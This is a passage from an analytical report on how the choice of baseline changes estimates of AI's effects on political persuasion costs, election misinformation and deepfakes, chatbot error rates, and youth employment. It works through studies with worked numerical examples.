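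Both estimates start from the same long-term effect in the first experiment, an increase of about five percentage points in support for the policy. But people in an experiment have to watch the video, while people at home can ignore it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen, Kalla and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, which cuts the effect to 0.05 percentage points. At $50 per thousand showings, persuading one person costs $100.

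For the chatbot, they assumed that 100% of the effect would survive. This difference in treatment determines which method looks cheaper.

| Share of the advertisement's effect that survives | Advertising cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert estimate, used in the study) | $100 |
| 2% | $50 |
| 14% (median expert estimate) | $7 |
| 60% (highest expert estimate) | $1.70 |

If slightly more than 2% of the effect survives, advertisements are cheaper than even the cheapest chatbot method. If the median estimate of 14% applied to both, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and chatbots about $340 to $530. The $50 advertising price came from practitioners who had bought advertisements in the 2024 election, while figures from Google gave a range of $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, advertisements would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if only 1% of the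 effect survived.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues chose assumptions that favour the chatbot, a reasonable precaution in a study of risk, and still concluded that chatbots were not a substantially greater threat than existing methods. Because of those assumptions, their figure of $48 to $74 is closer to a lower limit on the cost of the methods they tested than to a best estimate, so it does not prove that AI persuasion costs half as much as existing methods.

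The largest practical obstacle is that people have to choose to talk to the chatbot. The researchers tried three ways of finding them.

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The first two rows count anyone who typed at least one message. The typical participant in the experiment replied four times, so assuming the full effect after one message is generous. In the paid campaign on Meta, 102 people typed at least one message, but only 73 typed at least two. Counting only those 73 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73. Chen, Kalla and colleagues also found that people on Prolific were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people from Meta.

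Even when the researchers offered to pay, fewer than 1% of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement sent two or more messages. The researchers estimate that showing it to half of all American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to yield 5,500 persuaded voters. A month of video advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them if 1% of the effect survives, or 294,000 if 14% does.

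A "persuaded voter" in these calculations is someone who came to support a policy on university fees. Chen, Kalla and colleagues also call this a vote, but they did not observe any voting, and a person can change their mind on one policy without changing party. This affects the estimates for both chatbots and advertisements, so it matters more for the dollar amounts than for the ranking.

The comparison would change if people were already talking to the chatbot. Almost all of the study's cost came from recruiting participants, while running the model cost about five cents per conversation. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot would not need to recruit anyone. If its instructions to the chatbot had the same five-point effect, running the model would cost only about $1 per persuaded voter. But someone who opens a chatbot with their own question may be harder to steer than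 someone who agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose, and no experiment described here measured that difference.

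## Judging AI misinformation against what already circulates

Outside persuasion experiments, researchers usually estimate how much AI adds to misinformation by counting cases, such as fake videos of politicians. They may then compare the count with a baseline.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None (a raw count) | How many cases did someone find? | 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide in 2024 |
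| False content made by older means | How much of the problem involves AI? | One AI fake for every seven made by simpler methods in the 2024 US election |
| An earlier year or election | Is the use of AI growing? | Over 3,000 times as much spending on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms as in 2024 |

These figures measure content rather than harm, which also depends on how many people see a fake, how many believe it, and what they would have seen and believed without it.

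### The argument that demand is the limit

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. Their baseline is what people would read and watch if AI had not made false content cheaper. They reasoned that extra supply increases consumption only if misinformation is scarce or if people want more of it than they can find, and they saw no evidence of either. False content was already cheap to make and free to read, and most of it went unnoticed. A small group of very active users consumed most of the rest.

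Suppose someone sees 200 posts a day, two of them false. If AI doubles the number of false posts in existence but this person's interests and available time stay the same, they may still see only two a day. A count of false posts would then show a doubling, even though this person's exposure hadn't changed.

Simon and colleagues also considered whether AI could make misinformation more appealing. They estimated that the gain in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times as large for misinformation as for reliable news before AI added more misinformation than reliable news to what people see. The ratio is so high because AI can improve reliable news too, and people see far more of it. For example, if someone reads 95 reliable articles and five false ones, a 1% increase in reliable reading adds about one article, and false reading would have to rise by 19% to add as many. But the estimate covers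 only the net effect, and an extra accurate article about football doesn't help a reader whom a false article about vaccines has misled.

The evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies, and Simon and colleagues could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. They also assumed that AI would not make it much cheaper to reach people. A case from October 2026 raises some doubt about that assumption. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, under the names of seven invented reporters. Legitimate outlets published some of the stories, so convincing text gave the operatives an audience they did not have to pay for. But people could have written those stories by hand, and the count doesn't show how many the operatives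 would have placed that way.

### Fakes that people could have made without AI

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, one candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, using photo editors or voice actors, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

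They also compared AI fakes with "cheap fakes", such as a speech slowed down to make the speaker sound drunk. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the 2024 US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were over 20 times as common.

The best-known AI fake of that election was a phone message that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, the man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. If a voice impersonator would have charged $300, AI made the message 300 times cheaper but saved only $299. That saving would hardly matter to the consultant who commissioned the message and faced a $6 million fine. But for someone who wanted 1,000 different recordings, the cost would fall from $300,000 to $1,000. The review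 is therefore stronger evidence about single fakes than about fakes in bulk.

Even if someone could have made a fake without AI, they might not have. If, for example, people would have made 30 of the 39 deceptive items without AI but not the other nine, AI would be responsible for those nine, even though all 39 were cheap to produce by hand.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at 2024 and concluded that the large effects predicted for AI did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it. But AI's limited role may partly reflect restraint. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risks. It disputes the view that deepfakes are limited mainly by quality, cost and distribution. Campaigns can drop this caution quickly, and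 in 2026 PolitiFact reported signs that they were doing so.

### AI's share of what fact-checkers find

Fact-checkers' records provide newer figures that include misinformation made by older methods. *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), reports that 38 organisations in EDMO's network published 1,605 fact-checks in December 2025. The French edition adds that 252 of them concerned content made or altered with AI, a record share at the time. EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) gives 210 such fact-checks out of 1,361 for one month in mid-2026.

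| Measure and baseline | Change by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Number of AI-related fact-checks, compared with December | Down 17% |
| Share of all fact-checks, compared with December | Almost none (15.7% to 15.4%) |
| Share of all fact-checks, compared with May | Up 4 percentage points |

Someone could accurately describe the same month as showing a fall, no change or a sharp rise. EDMO thinks the rise since May probably came from a World Cup trend for AI-generated, often sexualised videos of football fans, so it may have had little to do with politics.

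The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact found confirmed or suspected AI content in 24% of the checks it published during the period covered by *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026). Including suspected cases may explain part of the gap with EDMO's 15%. Fact-checkers also choose what to investigate, so these percentages describe their own work better than all false content online.

AI's share of misinformation items also doesn't measure its share of the harm. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found that AI-generated misinformation was more likely than other misinformation to be entertainment, and that people perceived it as less believable and less harmful. But the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated AI-generated fake news as about 20% less accurate than human-written fake news but shared both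 at about the same rate, roughly 12%. At that rate, total sharing would stay about the same if AI articles replaced human ones, but would rise if people saw AI articles in addition to the human ones.

### The 2026 midterms

Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, as Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had identified less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 cycle, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

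The ratio shows that campaigns went from almost never using recognisable AI content to using it regularly, but not whether they now use a lot of it. It is also very sensitive to small undercounts in 2024. If the trackers had missed just $1 million of AI advertising that year, the true ratio would be about 180, while the increase in dollars would still be $186 million.

Total spending on political ads is a more stable baseline. It reached $12.06 billion in the 2025–26 cycle (Political Wire, *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion*, 2026), 8% above 2024 (Greenwood, *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, 2026).

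| Baseline | AI-generated ads in the 2026 cycle |
|---|---|
| AI-generated ads in 2024 | Over 3,000 times as much |
| All political ads in the 2026 cycle | 1.6% |
| Growth in all political ads since 2024 | About 21% |

The last row doesn't mean that AI caused a fifth of the growth, because campaigns would probably have spent most of the $187 million on ordinary ads instead.

The 1.6% almost certainly understates AI use. The Wesleyan Media Project's researchers look for AI disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, and they acknowledge in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that they miss less obvious cases. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 83% of political professionals said they use AI at work at least once a week, often for tasks like drafting scripts. If an ad with an AI-drafted script counted as AI-generated, the share could be many times higher. But the 1.6% may overstate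 deception, because it includes harmless uses and counts the full amount a campaign spent on showing an ad, even if AI made only part of it.

*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI. The figure comes from Wesleyan's October list of 220 ads, and Greenwood says 27% of them (about 59) had a disclaimer. Because researchers find some ads by searching for disclaimers, the list probably overstates the share that have them. If the researchers missed another 100 ads without disclaimers, the share with one would be 18%.

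A missing disclaimer also doesn't prove deception, and only 30 states require one. A comparison with ads that mislead by older means is missing. PolitiFact describes fake clips of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading out his real posts on X. A campaign could have shown the same posts as on-screen text, so the added harm is whatever voters took from the fake performance that they would not have taken from the text.

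The party figures also need a baseline, because a high Republican share of AI-generated ads would mean little if Republicans had paid for nearly all political advertising. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the AI-generated ads, in Deck's figures, but Republicans accounted for only 46% of political ad spending. In September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put their share of spending on AI-generated ads at 83%, almost twice their share of overall spending.

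### Chatbot errors and search errors

Chatbots can also misinform people who ask them honest questions. Audits of their answers often report an error rate with no baseline. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites one in which Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT Search to identify the sources of 200 quotations. It was confidently wrong about 146 (73%). In a later test, AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60% of the time.

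The matching test for this task would be to paste each quotation into an ordinary search engine and record how often the right article comes up first. Search engines are good at finding exact phrases, so the chatbots would probably do worse. A question such as whether a medicine is safe for children is harder to match, because a traditional search returns a list of links instead of an answer. Researchers could score the first link or the answers that people give after searching. People's answers are a closer measure of harm, because a reader may skip a bad link or choose it over a good one.

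Other audits lack a baseline too. In a medical test that Aral and colleagues describe, the sources that even a leading system cited failed to support about 30% of its individual claims. Checking the references in health articles by human writers would show how unusual that is. Ahmed reports that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, found in 2026 that chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories but that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video. People might do no better. Even professional fact-checkers struggle to identify fake audio with certainty, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*.

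Aral and colleagues compared the sources cited in Google's AI summaries with those in the traditional results for the same queries. They ran the same set of queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected 2.8 million results. The summaries cited significantly more low-credibility sources. But only about a fifth of the websites in each group had credibility ratings, and "low credibility" included sites that the rating service classed as medium. The study also did not measure errors, and an AI summary can misreport a good source or correctly report a poor one.

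The AI summaries also had less variety, but this result comes from comparing sentences within one summary with snippets from a whole page of separate websites. Sentences in a single answer would normally be more alike, whoever wrote them. A human-written summary of the same search results would be a better baseline for testing whether AI narrows what people read.

Two randomised experiments that Aral and colleagues summarise come closer to comparing errors. People using AI search finished in half the time of people using traditional search and were about as accurate when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. So the overall harm depends on how often the model is wrong. If its mistakes lower users' accuracy by 30 percentage points compared with searching, a model that is wrong 10% of the time lowers average accuracy by 3 points, and one that is wrong 30% of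 the time lowers it by 9. These experiments fit with the UK trial in which chatbots and search engines improved political knowledge by similar amounts, since a chatbot that is usually right would do about as well as search on average.

Users can catch errors by opening the sources. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center analysis in which people clicked a traditional result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% without one. The two groups of searches probably differed in other ways. In Aral and colleagues' data, AI summaries appeared for 60% of questions but only 12% of searches for a particular website. Someone looking for a website usually clicks on it, so the 15% probably overstates how often people would have clicked in the searches with summaries if the summaries had not been there.

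Traditional search is also becoming outdated as a baseline. In the same data, Google answered 67% of US queries with AI in 2025, up from 42% a year earlier.

### Harms that volume comparisons miss

Comparing the volume of AI fakes and older fakes works only if the older fakes did similar damage. Kapoor and Narayanan deliberately left out nonconsensual sexual images, child sexual abuse material, and the "liar's dividend", the benefit to a politician who can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. They regard all of these as real dangers.

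A fake sexual image of a private person may never reach a fact-checker, and it would be a negligible fraction of all false content if it did, so this harm should be measured by counting victims. Researchers could ask a representative sample of people whether anyone had made such an image of them, and compare the result with the rate before the tools became easy to use. If the rate rose from one person in 1,000 to six, a population of a million would have 5,000 more victims, but AI's share of misinformation would barely change. Where no earlier survey exists, researchers could use places where the tools are harder to get as the baseline.

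Loss of trust has to be measured differently, because it shows up as disbelief in things that are true. Suppose people who have seen few AI fakes believe 80% of genuine videos and 30% of fake ones, while people who have seen many believe 65% and 20%. A study that tested only fake videos would find that exposure had made people 10 percentage points less likely to believe them, but would miss the 15-point fall in belief in genuine videos.

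Simon and colleagues warn that exaggerated talk about AI fakes can reduce trust in accurate news. To separate this effect from that of the fakes, an experiment would need one group that sees AI fakes, another that only hears warnings about them, and a control group that gets neither.

Simon and colleagues point out that politicians disputed genuine recordings long before the current AI tools, as Donald Trump did with the "Access Hollywood" tape. The baseline for the liar's dividend should therefore be an older kind of denial. Researchers could show everyone the same genuine recording, with the politician calling it AI-generated in one version and deceptively edited in another. AI is responsible only for the extra doubt that the first excuse produces.

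## Estimating job losses against what would have happened without AI

An estimate of the jobs lost to AI depends on how many jobs there would have been without it. Economists can rarely assign AI to workers or firms at random, as researchers do in misuse trials, so they infer that number from employment at an earlier date, from employment among workers whose jobs AI affects less, or from the employment trend before AI spread.

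### Three estimates of one fall in employment

Suppose an economy has two groups of jobs, one more exposed to AI than the other. Exposure is how much of an occupation's work AI can do or already does. Employment in each group starts at an index of 100. A few years later, the more exposed jobs have fallen to 94 and the less exposed jobs have risen to 105. If the more exposed jobs had stayed on their old trend, they would have reached 108.

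| Baseline | Exposed jobs expected without AI | Actual | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting level | 100 | 94 | 6 points |
| Growth of less exposed jobs | 105 | 94 | 11 points |
| The old trend of exposed jobs | 108 | 94 | 14 points |

The calculation in the middle row is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the exposed group and subtracts the change in the less exposed group:

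(94 − 100) − (105 − 100) = −11

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of anything that hit both equally, such as a recession. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't test it directly, but they can check whether the groups followed the same trend before AI arrived.

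In the example, the check shows which of the last two rows gives the better estimate. If less exposed jobs were also on track to reach 108, something slowed them by 3 points and probably slowed exposed jobs too, so the best estimate of AI's effect is 11 points. If less exposed jobs were on track to reach only 105, exposed jobs were already growing faster before AI. The trends were therefore not parallel, and 14 points is the better estimate.

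### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The study ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

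If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 of these young workers for every 100 at the start. Instead they had 89, which is 19% fewer. This is the study's headline figure, but it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs, since almost half of the gap between 89 and 110 comes from growth in the other occupations. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

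Older workers in the same occupations provide a second baseline. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, so comparing the young workers with them also gives a shortfall of 19%. This makes it harder to attribute the shortfall to something that affected exposed occupations as a whole, such as weak demand for software. But it doesn't rule out causes that mainly affect beginners, such as remote work that makes them harder to train. If AI also increased demand for experienced staff, this comparison overstates the loss among young workers.

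The study's earlier headline figures were 13%, with data to July 2025, and 16%, with data to September 2025. They are not directly comparable with the new figure of 19%, because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. The new measure gives 15% for July 2025, so the gap grew by four points in under a year, rather than the six points suggested by comparing 13% with 19%. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, acknowledges that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to how the researchers specify the model.

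### Why unemployment shows no such gap

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares changes in unemployment rates. Since 2022 the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that AI had raised unemployment among the most exposed workers by 0.77 points. Difference-in-differences, which subtracts the rise among the least exposed workers, gives −0.08 points, which is close to zero.

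SIEPR's figures are compatible with a 19% gap among young workers, mainly because they cover all ages. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the loss would be at most about 1.2% of the sample's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of economy-wide displacement either. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%.

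Unemployment rates by occupation are also poorly suited to detecting a fall in hiring. Government statisticians classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not count as an unemployed programmer. A graduate who takes a café job instead is not unemployed. The unemployment rate for recent graduates, which does include first-time job seekers, reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points from three years earlier. That rise was about twice the rise in either of SIEPR's exposure groups, but the rate doesn't show which of those graduates wanted jobs exposed to AI.

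The data sources differ too. ADP's clients tend to be large, and the main sample includes only firms that survived throughout the period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, it grew only 2.2 points less, with a 95% interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more.

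The two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did slightly worse in the ADP data and much better in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the disagreement, but using unweighted responses widens the survey's overall gap to only 4.7 points. The 19% figure is therefore decent evidence about large employers of office workers but a poor guide to the size of any effect nationwide.

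### Which less exposed workers to compare with

The least exposed occupations include construction, cleaning and many healthcare jobs. They differ from software development in many ways besides exposure to AI, and any of those differences could have affected hiring since 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these differences by adjusting for them, which in effect compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones that are similar in those respects. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

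| Adjusted for | Difference | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15 points | ±9 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8 points | ±11 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and the margin of error then includes zero. Whether to make this adjustment depends on why graduates' jobs have done badly. If the pandemic disrupted their education and made them less attractive to employers, the unadjusted figure includes losses that AI didn't cause. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case graduates' jobs have done badly partly because of AI, and the adjustment removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, 9 and 18 points, as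 a range.

The adjustment is also difficult because the groups barely overlap in education. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% college graduates, so it has no close counterpart to software developers. Occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees allow a fairer comparison. Among these, the most exposed shrank and the least exposed grew, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

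Which workers are in the baseline group also depends on how researchers measure exposure. Brookings, an American think tank, points out that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure to AI but low on current use. A study based on potential exposure would put those clerks in the exposed group, while one based on current use could put them in the baseline. The choice of measure matters less for young workers in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure measures, and employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% under all of them.

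### When the decline began

If jobs exposed to AI were already in decline before ChatGPT, AI cannot have caused the early part of that decline. Brookings describes two studies from January 2026 that make this case. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations than in others, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They argue that the timing fits rising interest rates better. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand. Frank and colleagues found similar results in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

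Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, and that adjusting for this sensitivity leaves their estimate almost unchanged. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. Both points are reasonable, but the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. It may miss how the 2022 increases affected technology and finance jobs.

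In a follow-up from February 2026, which SIEPR summarises, the Stanford researchers added more controls and found no notable decline for entry-level workers until 2024. This suggests that other causes drove the fall in 2022 and 2023. It also makes AI a more plausible cause of the later decline, because AI models could do little office work in 2022 but much more by 2024.

In the longer ADP records, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose sharply relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked around mid-2020, and was back to roughly its 2018–19 relative level by November 2022. The estimated relative decline therefore depends on which of these dates is the baseline.

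| Starting date | Relative decline by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 average | About 17 points |
| Mid-2020 peak | About 30 points |
| November 2022 | About 18 points |

Starting at the peak would count the end of a temporary boom as job losses. The other two dates give almost the same answer, so the choice of November 2022 did not inflate the result.

The trend before November 2022 matters as well as the level in that month. Exposed jobs had already lost about 13 points relative to other jobs in the 29 months since the peak. At that pace, they would have lost another 19 points over the next 43 months, slightly more than the 18 they actually lost. So AI could account for the whole decline if the gap would otherwise have stopped at its old level, but for none of it if the earlier slide would have continued.

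Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the first baseline, arguing that a decline caused by a boom unwinding should stop once the boom has unwound. For the decline to continue, some other cause would have had to take over, and they name remote work and pandemic disruption to education as candidates. The strongest evidence for AI as a cause is that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but not consistently in those where people mostly work with it. Explanations based on interest rates or remote work don't predict that difference. The researchers used records of conversations with Claude to distinguish the two kinds of occupation.

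Measuring from a recent date can make the outlook seem much better. SIEPR reports that online postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to July 2026. Postings could have grown that year and still be far below their 2022 level. If they fell from 100 to 50 and then rose by 20%, to 60, they would still be 40% below where they started.

### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

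A past trend can serve as the baseline when there is no good comparison group. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have if employment had followed its 2005–19 path.

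Irwin and Brown also report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. These figures give two other estimates of the shortfall. The last row assumes that the rest of the economy had about 125 million jobs in April 2023, which makes its growth about 3.5%.

| Baseline | White-collar jobs expected now | Shortfall |
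|---|---|---|
| Level in April 2023 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| 2005–19 path | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Growth in the rest of the economy since April 2023 | About 33.7 million | About 1.8 million |

Small changes in the assumed growth rate have a large effect on the trend estimate, because the differences compound over the almost seven years since the end of 2019. The shortfall is about 1.5 million if white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate. Assuming growth 0.3 percentage points a year slower reduces the shortfall to about 0.8 million, and assuming growth 0.3 points faster raises it to about 2.2 million. With growth about 0.7 points a year slower, there would be no shortfall.

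Errors of this size are plausible in either direction. The years from 2005 to 2019 include the 2008–09 recession, so a trend that started in 2010 would probably be steeper and imply more missing jobs. But more Americans are now reaching retirement age, which slows the growth of the workforce, and accounting for this would imply fewer missing jobs. Researchers could fit the trend to several periods, such as 2005–19, 2010–19 and 2015–19, and report the range of results. They could also use the trend from the seven years before 2012 to forecast employment in 2019, then measure the error. If that forecast missed by a million jobs when chatbots were not a factor, a shortfall of 1.5 million would be much less striking.

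The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. The boom affects the baselines differently. If the old path rose by 1% a year, it would have stood at about 32.3 million in April 2023, some 300,000 below actual employment. Firms that had hired too many people could then have cut 300,000 jobs, almost half of the 700,000 lost since that date, just to return to the path. But a return to the path doesn't explain why employment is now 1.5 million below it.

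The researchers say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", which agrees with the ADP data. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy barely changed. These are relative changes, so a share that averaged 20% would now be between 18.4% and 19.4%. The average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when the entry-level share may have been unusually high.

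The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs don't necessarily mean 1.5 million fewer jobs overall, because some of the people who would have filled them are probably among the 4.4 million extra workers elsewhere. Those people may earn less than they would have in an office, which would still be a harm, but a count of jobs doesn't measure it.

### Workers and firms that have not adopted AI

Exposure describes what AI might do to an occupation, whether or not a particular employer uses it. Some researchers therefore compare people or firms that have adopted AI with others that have not. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark by linking data on workers' use of AI to data on their employers. According to SIEPR's summary of the revised version of their study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, adoption has changed which tasks people do and how they spend their time, but has not yet affected their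 employment, hours or earnings.

This is good evidence that AI was not pushing large numbers of Danish workers out of their jobs, but it is less informative about people who were never hired. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates, as the American data suggest, then comparing employees who use AI with employees who don't will miss the main effect, because the graduates who weren't hired are in neither group.

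Comparing firms can account for hiring, but firms choose whether to adopt AI. SIEPR also reports a study of clients of Ramp, an expense-management company, in which firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10% over the next two years. Without a baseline, that figure doesn't show AI's effect, because expanding firms have more money to spend on new software and might have grown by 10% anyway. If similar firms without AI grew by 12%, adoption would be associated with slightly fewer jobs, and if they grew by 4%, with considerably more. Ramp's clients are also disproportionately technology firms, so the average American firm would not be a suitable baseline.

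Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not make this comparison themselves, because ADP's data do not identify the firms. They also warn that firms may act in anticipation of AI. A bank that expects to automate its back office next year may stop recruiting for it now. Until the software arrives, researchers would count the bank as a non-adopter. Its hiring freeze would then lower the baseline and hide part of AI's effect.

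Asking managers how AI has affected jobs avoids the need for a comparison group, but each manager has to imagine what would have happened without AI. In Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on employment, and equal numbers report gains and losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said that AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. Brookings is wary of companies' own accounts, since a chief executive would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit they hired too many people. This bias should inflate reports of AI job losses, so the low number of reports is stronger evidence that such losses are rare. But managers may also fail to notice effects that build up slowly, such as leaving vacancies unfilled.

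### Earlier technologies as a baseline

Researchers can also compare the pace of change with the pace when earlier technologies spread. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, popularised a comparison based on the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. One common measure of change is the percentage of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. Suppose three occupations employ 50%, 30% and 20% of workers, and later 46%, 31% and 23%. The first occupation's share has fallen by 4 points, so 4% of workers would have to switch to it.

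Brookings reports that the US occupational mix has changed over the past three years at about the same pace as it did when computers spread commercially after 1984 and when the internet did after 1996. The pace has not increased since ChatGPT came out. The comparison also depends on the period chosen, since the mix changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but more slowly than in the 1910s or in the 1940s and 1950s, when many people left farming for factories and offices.

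This evidence counts against claims that AI has already disrupted work on an unprecedented scale. But a pace of change equal to that of the computer and internet eras could still include a substantial contribution from AI, because those technologies also changed employment. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would need to know how fast the mix of jobs would have changed in the 2020s without it, and they can't learn that from the years after 1984.

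The measure also misses changes within an occupation. If firms replaced 10,000 junior programmers with 10,000 senior ones, the occupational mix would stay the same. Most of the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found is between young and older workers in the same occupations, so the measure would miss most of it.

Timing is another difficulty. SIEPR notes that the economic returns from the computer revolution did not become measurable until the late 1990s, long after firms began investing heavily in personal computers. By that standard, three or four years after chatbots launched is too early to expect large measurable effects. But chatbots reached workers faster than computers did, because people could use them on machines they already owned. Comparing the two technologies at the same level of adoption, such as when 40% of workers used them, would account for this difference better than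 comparing them the same number of years after launch.

### When AI also changes employment in the comparison group

Difference-in-differences assumes that AI has not affected employment in the less exposed group, which may be wrong. Graduates who can't find work as programmers may take less exposed jobs, raising employment in that group. Cheaper software may help a building firm expand. Or people who lose well-paid office jobs may spend less in restaurants, which then employ fewer waiters. In each case the estimate still measures how far employment in the two groups has diverged, but not how many jobs AI has destroyed or created.

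The ADP figures show how much this could matter. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 were in the other three. By June 2026 the more exposed groups had fallen to about 51 and the less exposed groups had risen to about 47, a total of 98. The table shows results for three possible growth rates without AI. Each rate is applied to both sets of groups, because difference-in-differences requires the assumption that they would have grown at the same rate.

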